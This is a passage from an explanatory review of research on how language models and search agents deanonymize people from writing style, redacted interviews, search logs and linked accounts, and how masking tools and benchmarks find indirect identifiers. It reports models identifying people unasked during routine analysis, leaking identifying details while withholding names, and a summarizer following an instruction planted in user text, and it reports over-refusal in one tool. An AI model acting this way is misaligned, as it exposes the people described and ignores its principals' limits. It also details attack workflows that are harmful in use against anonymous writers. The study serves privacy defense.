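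Averages also understate the danger because the better models' stated confidence helps predict which answers are right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of all its answers. An attacker can therefore discard the low-confidence answers and keep the rest. DeepSeek's confidence is a much poorer guide, averaging 43% for answers that were right 5% of the time.

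In the Reddit test, the model had to name the username behind each comment from memory. The comments were at least 200 words long, and the researchers had removed any mention of the username. Fable 5.2 was right for 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the year to May 2026, 13% for those with up to 50 posts and comments there, and 69% for those with more than 500. It identified the username for 79% of comments in a forum on C++ programming, but only 13% in one on anthropology. A username is not a legal name, and these comments had already been posted publicly under one. The threat is to people who post something sensitive from a second account or on another site, believing that nothing connects it to their first account.

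### Who is exposed

Recall depends on how much of a person's writing a model has read, but AI companies do not disclose their training data. As a substitute, Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor than account activity of which accounts it could identify.

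Other measures of exposure show the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of the stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. For the ICML reviewers, the outside measure most correlated with the model's success was how often a reviewer's name appeared near that of a machine learning conference in a public collection of training text. That correlation was only 0.31, but those for the number of papers (0.13) and citations (0.11) were weaker. The link with training data is plausible and consistent, but nobody outside the companies can check it directly.

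More reasoning mainly helps a model identify people who are less familiar to it. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated very familiar, it was right 88% of the time at its lowest effort setting and 89% at its highest. On accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%, although there were only 19 of them. On accounts it rated unfamiliar, accuracy was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

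Asking the model the same question several times would add less. Over five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%, so combining its answers could change the outcome only for the remaining 12%.

### Style as an identifier

Reviewers are much easier to identify when they cite their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who did so and 17% of those who didn't. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation.

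Knowing who works on a topic explains only some of this. When Opus 5.5 was given just five keywords and asked who works on the subject, it named a co-author for 12% of 34 new papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text when it was asked who wrote the paper. The relative gap was larger for journal reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself.

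The extra clues in a review could come from the reviewer's opinions and expertise, or from their style. To separate the two, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the style but keep the content. On reviews contributed by six researchers, the accuracy of both Opus 5.5 and Argon dropped from about 41% to 15%. A rewrite may also blur some of the content, but so large a drop suggests that much of the signal was in the wording. For papers, where the research itself helps identify its authors, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%.

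Texts by AI models allowed the researchers to make a cleaner comparison. They had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from identical briefs, so the subject could not reveal which company's model had written a text. Fable 5.2 still named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The clues mentioned by the detecting models included spaces around dashes, a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and a missing comma before "and". Naming a company is far easier than naming a person, since there are only a few companies to choose from. Even so, Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time for the eight smaller labs in the test.

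None of those habits identifies anyone by itself, and many do not appear in any one place in the text. A combination of twelve independent habits, each shared by half of all writers, would on average fit one writer in 4,096, and ICML has fewer reviewers than that. Real habits overlap, so it takes more than twelve to identify someone, but a page of prose can contain many. Blanking one quotation mark or one odd phrase removes almost none of this evidence. A text can therefore identify its writer even if no single span does, and a tool that looks for identifying spans may find nothing to mark.

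When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story to Joyce Carol Oates, it cited the theme together with sentence fragments that lack a subject, sentences that begin with "For" and menacing speech without quotation marks. Such explanations do not necessarily show how the model arrived at the name. Imitation provides better evidence that models store a person's style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two comments as that user. For 45% of the accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments, the model then attributed at least one of the imitations to the user it had imitated.

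Writing style can identify the writer, who may not be the person the text is meant to protect. The style of the complaint about the veterinarian could identify the client who wrote it, but not the veterinarian. In a first-person post, a witness statement or an anonymous review, however, the writer is the person being protected.

### Defenses against authorship attacks

Rewriting a text with AI protects the least-known writers best. On Reddit, it reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy from 17% to 10%. But for 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, it named the writer of 32 before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterward. Having an AI write the whole text seems to hide people better. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the journal reviews that a detection tool classed as human and 3.5% of those it classed as AI-written. Reviewers who use AI may also be less well known, which could explain part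 of the gap.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of the requests made through the direct interface that software developers use. But through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the direct interface. In a closer look at 500 of the comments, its refusals in Claude Code mostly cited the harm of naming the wrong person, and much less often privacy.

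Deleting old posts does not help against models that have already learned from them. It could help against later models, but only if the posts are deleted before the company training those models, or anyone whose collections it uses, has copied them.

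## What changes when the model can search the web?

Web search can supply knowledge that a model did not get from its training. In the Swiss court test, news articles supplied this knowledge to GPT-4, but the researchers knew that their small collection contained the answers. On the open web, an agent has to find the right page itself, and there may not be one. With search, though, the subject no longer has to be well known, because a staff page or a single local newspaper report may be enough to identify them.

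### From a description to a name

A search agent first builds a profile of the text's subject from stated and inferred facts. It looks for pages that fit part of the profile and collects the names of candidates. It then checks each candidate against the remaining details. Finally, it names someone, often with a stated level of confidence, or gives no answer.

Some details help the agent find a candidate, and others help it check one. In the veterinarian's case, a news report on the fire at the riding school might supply a name, and the degree from Utrecht could then help confirm or rule out that candidate. Of the other 29 vets in the county who treat mostly horses, three also studied in Utrecht, so a wrong candidate from that group would pass this check about one time in ten. None of those three plays the cello, so a horse vet who passes both checks must be the right one, even though the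 cello may be useless for finding her. Deleting the fire may prevent the agent from finding her, whereas if an editor deletes only Utrecht and the cello, the agent may still find her but cannot be sure it has the right person.

### Linking accounts to people

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested a search agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Their public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing direct identifiers such as the user's name, account handles and personal websites, but it could keep employers, universities, hobbies and colleagues' names. From these summaries, the agent named the right person for 226 users (67%) and the wrong one for 25, a precision of 90%. For nearly all the others, it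 gave no name.

The results depended on what people had written about. On Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for advice on software careers. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts discussed general software topics and mentioned no employer or project that would distinguish the writer.

Web search is hard to test under controlled conditions because researchers cannot see how a search engine chooses its results. Lermen and colleagues therefore also ran matching tests without web access, in which the right answer was always in a fixed pool of candidates. A language model condensed each person's posts into a profile, and the system converted each profile into a list of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar lists. The system used these lists to produce a shortlist of candidates. Stronger models then compared those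 candidates in detail and rated the best match.

The researchers built three datasets. In the first, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts in a pool of about 89,000. In the second, they matched what each of 9,781 Reddit users had written in the largest film forum to what they had written in smaller ones. In the third, they split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts a year apart and searched for each user's later part among 10,000 candidates. The system achieved up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with nearly 0% for the best method without a language model.

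That older method was an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings, and it works less well when prose must first be converted into columns. The gap is much smaller on data that is already in columns. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack on random samples of 1,000 subscribers, again without web access. Given two slightly falsified ratings, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53% of the time. The older method was right 56% or 60% of the time, depending on how large a discrepancy in dates it allowed. The 60% is the fairer comparison, because the study shifted the dates by up to 21 days and only that setting allowed for shifts that large. With eight ratings, all the methods were right at least 97% of the time.

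In the film test, users were much easier to match when they had mentioned more of the same films in both places. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues' system found 3% of the users who had only one film in common and 48% of those who had ten or more. Recall fell gradually as the pool of candidates grew. When the system matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision was 82% among 100 candidates, 68% among 1,000 and 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend to a million candidates gives about 45%, although nobody has tested a pool of that size.

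A bigger difficulty for a real attacker is that many people have no counterpart in the pool at all, and any match the system proposes for them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express precision as

πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a counterpart. Among those people, T is the share whom the system matches correctly, and M is the share whom it matches to someone else. Among people without a counterpart, F is the share for whom it proposes a match. Suppose that T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%. If everyone has a counterpart, precision is 96%. If only one person in a hundred has one, precision falls to 33%, even though T, M and F are unchanged.

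The researchers calculated that a version of their system would still find 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a counterpart. This estimate depends on the system having made no false matches when tested on about 5,000 people without a counterpart. A single false match would have lowered the calculated precision to about 4%, so an error rate too low to show up in that test could still make most of the attack's matches wrong.

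People who link their accounts publicly are also probably easier to identify than those who try to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate their recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to more careful users. Even if it does, precision will be lower for those users, because there will be fewer right guesses for the same number of wrong ones.

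### Real interviews and search histories

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked people about their use of AI at work. The company had redacted some details. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that seemed to discuss published work. An agent then searched for the publications. It reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the interviews with the publications by hand.

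Six is 25% of the 24 but only 5% of all the scientists. A match to a paper with several authors also leaves several possible interviewees, but some of the matches were theses, which have a single author.

The scientists had described their methods, the course of a project and the makeup of their team, which together can be as distinctive as a name. They gave some of these details in answer to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. In the seventh case, Li concluded that the paper was probably still under review. Once published, it could expose the interviewee even if the transcript stayed the same. Some participants had criticized their collaborators or doubted their own technical skills, and some had described uses of AI that might break a journal's or employer's rules.

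Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews said that nothing would be "personally attributed to you", which participants could easily take as a promise of anonymity.

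Other researchers tried to identify people from the same interviews. Lermen and colleagues' agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers accepted nine after checking them. Ko and colleagues confirmed six, but could not tell whether these were the same six as Li's. *AgentDoxx* covers all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. A verified match had to recur in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. This rule removes lucky guesses but not mistakes the agent makes every time. In the first pass, the agent reported a confident find for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these it had only found the published dataset.

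Ko and colleagues also tested search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and excluded any in which people had searched for their own name. A search agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could then confirm from public records. Identifying someone this way links their name to all their old searches, which may include searches about an illness, a debt or a lawsuit.

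In a smaller test, the agent received 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 people. It named only one person, and it was right. Most conversations contained only enough information to narrow the search to a broad group.

### Identification that nobody requested

The researchers had told the agents in these tests to look for a match. To test whether a model would also connect an anonymous record to a person while doing something else, Ko and colleagues created 60 pairs of small invented tables. Each pair had one anonymous table and one that identified its subjects. Each table had ten rows, and exactly one person appeared in both. The tables shared five columns, two of which contained rare values. A user might ask, for example, whether customers who write many reviews also spend more, which requires using both tables but doesn't require identifying anyone.

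In 77% of these tasks, Claude 4.5 nevertheless pointed out the person who appeared in both tables. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked the models to find the overlap, GPT-5's rate rose to 85%, so its low rate in the ordinary tasks did not come from a lack of ability. The tables were far simpler than real ones, with only ten rows each, so the match was easy to notice. The experiment shows that an agent can identify people as a side effect of ordinary analysis, but not how often this happens in practice.

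An added instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's rate in the ordinary tasks from 77% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 13% to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 97% to 92% for Claude and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5. When the user asked for a particular customer's anonymous record, Claude's completion rate fell from 99% to 45%. Ko and colleagues regard this as excessive refusal, but the user was asking Claude to identify someone, and much of the drop is therefore the instruction's intended effect.

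### A test with known answers

Nobody outside Anthropic can check who gave its interviews, so nobody can say how many identifications the agents missed or got wrong. *AgentDoxx* avoids this problem by using invented interviews with real people. The researchers chose 822 people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work. They gathered facts from web pages these people had linked to, then had GPT-5.4-mini write an interview with each person about AI at work. The interviews stated 31% of the facts outright and implied another 22%.

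The researchers then removed people's names and other direct identifiers, and blocked search results from the forum itself. To check whether the interviews were realistic, they asked 30 people to distinguish 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones from Anthropic. The participants were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers tested 15 combinations of model, reasoning effort and web access. The best five identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the subjects. Two of these used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. The five averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview, so a longer search did not mean a better result. But more reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 38.9% to 48.1%, and that of the smaller GPT-5 Mini from 24.8% to 38.7%.

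Blocking web access did not remove the risk, because the models could still recall people from their training data. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15% to 28% of the subjects without search. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, identified 2.8%.

Several differences likely explain why the rate was 48% here but 3.4% for Anthropic's interviews. Everyone in the test had a public presence, and the model that wrote the interviews was told to include as many facts as it naturally could from web pages that an agent could find. A nurse or an accountant may say nothing in an interview that appears on the web, so 48% is too high for the general public. The 3.4% may be too low for what the best agents could find in Anthropic's interviews, because the researchers searched for the real interviewees mainly with GPT-5.4-mini, which was not among the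 15 configurations, and counted only matches that recurred.

### Discovery and corroboration

An agent can use the web to find a name it did not have or to check one it already suspected. The researchers use the search records to tell these apart. If the subject's name appears in the results before the agent searches for it, they call the identification a discovery. If the agent searches for the name before any result has mentioned it, they call it corroboration.

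Models with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in their balance of corroboration and discovery. Kimi K3 identified 22.4% of the subjects by corroboration and 19.1% by discovery. For the two Gemini models, and for GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort, discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration. To check the distinction, the researchers ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash again without web access. They still identified about 80% of the people they had corroborated, but only 25% and 18%, respectively, of those they had discovered.

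The difference matters to anyone who wants to stay hidden, because taking down an old web page may prevent a discovery but not recall.

The agents failed mainly because their searches did not return the subject's name. When the name appeared in the results, they identified the subject in 91.2% of cases, but even the most successful configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the subjects.

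That 91.2% reflects memory as well as reading skill, however. An agent that already suspects the right person and searches for the name will almost certainly see it in the results, so its later success depends as much on what it remembered as on what it read. People whose names come up easily may also be easier to confirm.

Some failed identifications harm a third person. When an agent had retrieved the right name but still answered incorrectly, it named someone else 81.6% of the time. An employer trying to identify a whistleblower might then confront an innocent colleague.

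Results also varied by occupation, with the configurations identifying an average of 51% of the professors with high confidence but only 6% of the actors. The researchers attribute this gap to universities listing a professor's employer, field and publications together, and to actors sharing each film credit with a large cast. Another possible reason is that the actors' interviews contained only a quarter of the facts collected about them.

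### What confidence labels add

An agent in *AgentDoxx* could suggest several people for one interview, so most of its suggestions had to be wrong. For the six strongest configurations with web access, between 18% and 45% of suggestions were correct. That share rose to between 89% and 97% among suggestions that the models had labeled as high or very high confidence. As in the authorship tests, filtering by confidence removed most of the errors, but it also removed some correct suggestions, keeping between 17% and 92% of them depending on the configuration.

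Some models made confident suggestions more often when they could search the web. Kimi K3 did so for 39% of the interviews with web access and 12% without it, and more than 93% of those suggestions were correct in both cases. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was overconfident without web access. Only 55% of the suggestions it labeled as very high confidence were correct, compared with 99% when it could search.

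The labels also mean different things in different models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97% of the very-high-confidence suggestions were correct, but only 44% of the high-confidence ones. An attacker therefore needs a set of cases with known answers to learn how far to trust a particular model.

### Defenses against a searching attacker

*AgentDoxx* compared defenses by applying each one to 143 interviews and having 12 of the configurations attack them again. At least one of the 12 had already identified the subject of each interview, and the sample deliberately included easy and hard cases, so the starting accuracy of 75.1% is not a typical success rate. The table shows the average over the 12 configurations and the results for three of them, all with web access. "Marked spans" are passages that a small model had selected as identifying.

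| Treatment | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 42.7% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| Paraphrase of marked spans | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 16.8% |
| Entity masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 18.2% |
| Redaction of marked spans | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 10.5% |
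| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% | 46.2% | 14.7% |
| Privacy instruction to the attacker | 0 | 21.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 47.6% |

Entity masking did little against the strong models, and at least one attacker still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. The software found few words to mask because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases. Paraphrasing the masked text helped more, but it left most of the subject's life story intact.

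The researchers also replaced true details with false ones of the same kind. Treated this way, the veterinarian's passage might say that she studied in Vienna and plays the flute. The substitutions cut average accuracy by more than half, but at least one attacker still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. Several reasoning models detected that some details did not fit, but treated them as transcription errors and kept the candidate who matched the rest.

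False details have other drawbacks. The model that inserted them worked from a list of facts about each subject, which someone publishing interviews will rarely have. The false details also made the interviews untrue, so a researcher studying where vets train couldn't rely on a text with an invented university. They may also happen to match a real person.

The privacy instruction had the largest effect on average, but its effect varied sharply between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified none of the subjects when instructed not to. GPT-5 Mini at its lowest effort still identified 58.0%, compared with 61.5% without the instruction, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more subjects with the instruction than without it.

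Withholding a name also did not always protect the subject. The 12 configurations produced 1,716 answers to the 143 interviews, and 989 of them named no one. Of those, 58% still described the subject's distinguishing details, such as occupation, institution and research area. One gave a research fellow's field, two institutions and an unusual type of post, which would be enough for a reader to look the person up.

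In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort both scored 0% for naming the subject, so they would look equally safe in an evaluation that counts only the names in final answers. But Gemini retrieved the subject's name for 62% of the interviews and described the evidence in almost every answer, while GPT-5.6 Terra retrieved the name for 18% and usually returned nothing.

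Unlike the other treatments, the instruction changes the attacker and leaves the text as it was. A company that runs a chatbot can add such an instruction for its users, but someone who publishes interviews cannot, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. For a publisher, the relevant figures are those for changes to the text, and none of those changes brought the average below 34%.

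### Learning from attacks which words identify someone

The marked spans in the table come from an experiment that bears directly on whether models recognize indirect identifiers. *AgentDoxx* gave GPT-5.4-mini the interview, the list of facts about its subject, and records of the attacks, which showed what the agent searched for, what it found and, for some models, how it reasoned. GPT-5.4-mini had to identify which combinations of details had created the risk and mark the exact words that conveyed them.

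They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to reproduce the analyzer's marks, and tested it on the 143 interviews, which they had kept out of its training. Training reduced the share of characters that the small model marked from 8.22% to 2.66%. Its precision, the share of the characters it marked that the analyzer had also marked, rose from 20% to 77%. Its recall, the share of the analyzer's marked text that it found, rose from 40% to 52%.

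Redacting the trained model's spans cut the attackers' average accuracy from 75.1% to 35.1%, while entity masking cut it only to 62.0%. The comparison favors the trained model because it removed about six times as much text. It is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better words, since no test had masking or random deletion remove the same amount. When the researchers paraphrased instead of deleting, the trained model's spans gave slightly less protection than masking (48.4% versus 45.9% attacker accuracy) but changed less of the text.

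The results still show that a model with seven billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary workstation, can learn something about which phrases identify people. It is uncertain how well this would transfer to other attackers or interview questions, because the attackers in the final test were the same ones whose records were used to mark the training texts, and every interview followed the same eight questions. The analyzer is also an imperfect standard, because its marks are one model's interpretation of the attacks, and a detail that no agent searched for may still identify the subject to a neighbor.

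### The cost of an investigation

Most people have been protected more by not being worth an investigator's time than by redaction. Search agents weaken this protection because they are cheap. Li spent less than 50 cents and about four minutes on each interview, and Lermen and colleagues spent between one and four dollars on each profile.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with professional investigators. The task was different because they started with a volunteer's name and had to answer intrusive questions about the person's family, relationships and whereabouts. The agent matched the professionals at about one eighteenth of the cost. Antipov (2026) gives the details in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study. Three private detectives correctly answered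 55% of 88 questions about seven volunteers, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70.

Seven volunteers are a small sample, and the detectives could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. Antipov also reports that almost 97% of the participants who reviewed the agent's full dossier on them found at least one error. In one case, the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister.

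## Can models point to the details that give an identity away?

An editor who knows that an attacker can find the veterinarian still needs someone to point out which details make this possible. Researchers who compare a model's marks with human ones often combine precision P and recall R into a single score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. For example, the model that marked the veterinarian's passage with 75% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.67.

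### Why two editors can disagree and both be right

The comparison assumes that the human marks are correct, but a text with indirect identifiers often has several correct sets of marks. Suppose a shorter passage mentions only the horses, Utrecht and the cello. One editor deletes the cello, which leaves the four vets in the county who treat mostly horses and studied in Utrecht. Another deletes the horses and Utrecht, which leaves the five who play the cello. Both editors have protected the veterinarian about equally well, but they marked no words in common, so scoring one against the other would give an F1 of zero.

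Which details should be marked also depends on who will read the text, and an annotator who has never heard of the fire may see no reason to mark it. RAT-Bench avoids this problem by giving the edited text to an attacker, but if the attacker still works out the identity, the result does not show which detail the tool overlooked.

### Court cases marked by law students

For the Text Anonymization Benchmark, twelve law students in Oslo spent about 800 hours marking the 1,268 European court cases. For each case, Pilán and colleagues gave them the name of one person to protect. The students first marked every span of text that contained personal information and sorted the spans into eight types: names, codes such as case numbers, places, organizations, demographic attributes, dates and times, quantities, and everything else. They then decided which spans to mask and labeled each of those as a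 direct or an indirect identifier. They also flagged confidential facts, such as a person's religion or illness, and linked different mentions of the same entity, such as "John Smith" and "Mr Smith".

Students decided whether to mask an indirect identifier based on what an outsider could know. Under the guidelines, other people may well know the date of someone's hospital admission, but not the exact time of a trip to the grocery store. Students were to treat anything they could typically find on the web as public, except the court's own published judgments. These include the applicants' names, so if they had counted as public, no amount of masking would have helped, because anyone could search for a few phrases from a masked case and find the original.

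The students marked 155,006 spans and classed 4.4% as direct identifiers and 63.4% as indirect ones, leaving 32% unmasked. Papadopoulou and colleagues, who used the same data, report 64.4% as indirect and 31.2% as unmasked. The students masked 90% of the dates but only 48% of the demographic attributes, such as job titles and ethnicity. They often disagreed about whether a span was direct, indirect or harmless, with agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes and some from equally good solutions, but the figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

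Pilán and colleagues therefore kept each student's marks and scored programs against all of them. They calculated recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers, because missing a name matters more than missing a nationality. An entity counted as found only if the program masked every mention of it. Precision gave more weight to words that are hard to guess from the rest of the text, so needlessly masking a predictable word lowered a program's precision only slightly.

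Their worked example is a short text in which John Doe, a British researcher, brings a numbered case against Sweden on a given date. Both annotators mark the name and case number as direct identifiers. As indirect identifiers, one marks "British" and the date, and the other marks "Sweden", "researcher" and the date. A program that masks the name, case number and date finds all the direct identifiers but only two of the five indirect marks (both for the date), so its recall on indirect identifiers is 40%. To reach 100%, it would have to mask everything either annotator marked, even if either annotator's choices alone would protect Doe. The scoring reflects the annotators' differences, but it still penalizes a program for choosing only one of several good solutions.

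Presidio, a masking tool from Microsoft, found 46% of the direct identifiers in the test cases and 76% of the indirect ones. It missed all the case numbers, each of which identifies the applicant. After training on the students' annotations, a Longformer, a language model built for long documents, found all the direct identifiers and 92% of the indirect ones, with a precision of 85%. It did worst on organizations, demographic attributes and the miscellaneous type. A fairly small model can thus learn to imitate annotators on one kind of document, but a third of the spans in these cases are dates, which are easy to spot.

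### Measuring the risk of each span

Few fields have a thousand annotated documents available for training. Papadopoulou and colleagues compared five methods for estimating which spans are risky, and some of the methods need little or no training data. The most interesting one measures how a language model's predictions change when a span is removed. The model estimates the probability of a target word from the rest of the text, then estimates it again with another span blanked. In a biography of an "American television producer", the model gives "American" a probability of about 99%, which drops to 13% when "television producer" is blanked. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the program masks the span that caused it.

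The table shows how the five indicators did on the court cases, using spans that people had already marked as personal information.

| Indicator | What it checks | Precision | Recall of indirect identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask every span | Nothing | 52% | 100% |
| Probability | How hard the span is to guess from its context | 61% | 92% |
| Span classification | The same, plus the wording of the span | 74% | 92% |
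| Removal | How much the span helps a model guess other spans | 52% | 100% |
| Sequence labeling | Whether a model trained on the students' decisions would mask any of it | 87% | 95% |
| Web search | Whether searches for the span and for the person's name return the same page | 95% | 1% |

Removal did no better than masking every span because it masked almost all of them. One reason is that the researchers chose the threshold that maximized the sum of precision and the two recall scores, and masking every span already gives a perfect score on both recall measures.

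The method also has a more basic weakness in that it measures how well details predict one another, and such details add the least information about who someone is. "Has a degree in veterinary medicine" makes "veterinarian" easy to guess but doesn't rule out any vets. The detail about the cello reduces the candidates from four to one, but removing it would hardly change the model's guesses because it doesn't help predict the horses or Utrecht.

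The web search was right about nearly everything it flagged but missed almost all the indirect identifiers, because it looked up only one span at a time. The probability indicator relied mainly on the type of span and needed only about 1% of the training cases, so it seems to have learned mostly that annotators mask some types more often than others. Sequence labeling, the Longformer approach again, came closest to the human decisions, but it also depends most on having such decisions to learn from.

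### Hospital notes and the effect of easy categories

Baroud and colleagues had two annotators mark 6,199 indirect identifiers in 100 discharge summaries from an American hospital. They then trained BERT on 75 of the summaries and tested it on the other 25. It reached an F1 of 0.85 over all spans, but only 0.55 when each of the nine categories counted equally. The table shows the reason for the difference between the two scores.

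| Category | Share of all spans | Agreement between annotators (F1) | BERT (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times and ages | 64.6% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Medical facilities and staff | 22.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Family | 4.4% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Habits and lifestyle | 2.3% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Appearance | 2.1% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Circumstances, such as an accident | 1.6% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Work, insurance, legal status and criminal history | 1.0% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
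| Other, such as language or ethnicity | 0.5% | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Missed or paraphrased direct identifiers | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Most of the spans are phrases like "postoperative day number 5" or the time of a blood test, which are easy to find but would do little to help a stranger identify the patient. Recalculated from the category results, BERT's F1 falls from 0.85 to about 0.76 without time expressions, and to about 0.60 without facilities and staff as well.

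BERT did poorly at finding circumstances, such as a patient having "crashed his car into a dumpster". It found about seven of the 30 in the test set, and roughly four out of five spans it labeled as circumstances were wrong. It had only 69 examples to learn from, and each accident is different. The annotators had trouble too, but their agreement of 0.59 is far above BERT's 0.20, so an unclear definition explains only part of the difficulty.

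Language models not trained for the task scored even lower. The best of those with seven to 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 14B, had an F1 of 0.51 over all spans. A compressed version of the much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.48, so size alone did not help. The models sometimes changed the wording of a span, did not follow the required format or added details that were not in the notes. Some of these errors reflect difficulty copying text exactly more than difficulty recognizing risky details.

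The scoring also put the language models at a disadvantage. BERT had thousands of examples from which to learn that the annotators marked even the time of a blood test, whereas the language models had only a description of each category and at most three examples. A model that treated all time expressions as harmless could not have exceeded 36% recall, even if it found everything else the annotators marked, such as accidents and scars. The results therefore do not show what the strongest current models can do, or even how well the tested models noticed the details that matter most.

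A model can also flag too many details. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*, Falis, Gruber and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for rare details that could make a patient identifiable. It found some real risks, but many of its flags were false alarms or concerned details that could not identify anyone. A rare detail can identify a patient only if an attacker can also learn it from somewhere else. An unusual blood value may be unique in the hospital but useless to anyone who has never seen the patient's results. Each false alarm takes a reviewer's time or, if nobody checks it, leads to the loss of a piece of medical information.

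### Names that do not look like names

Models depend on superficial cues even when finding names, which should be easier than finding accidents or hobbies. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. They put the names into short texts that would also make sense if the word were not a name. Most models took Adomite for a substance in a text where someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site and adds that the culprit was probably there for a few days.

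GPT-4o recognized 98% of common first names in the same texts, but only 57% of the ambiguous names and 10% of those that resemble minerals. The best of the ten language models, o3-mini, found 80% of the ambiguous names. GPT-4o classified at least 40% of the ambiguous names inconsistently, treating the same word as a person in one sentence and as something else in another.

The test was deliberately hard. When the researchers asked 22 volunteers about names that models often got wrong, the volunteers recognized only about half as names of people. They also missed a fifth of the ordinary names. Real documents usually give more context, and newer models may do better. Still, a single missed name can identify someone even if everything else is masked. Recognizing an indirect identifier requires the same kind of judgment, because a model must tell from context whether a word gives information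 about the person, usually without a capital letter as a hint.

Text that resembles an instruction can cause further misses. Pham and colleagues tested the summarizing step of Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual users. When users in simulated conversations asked the chatbot to keep an ambiguous name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the summaries contained the name about four times as often, apparently because the summarizing model followed a request meant for the chatbot.

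### A filter with eight categories

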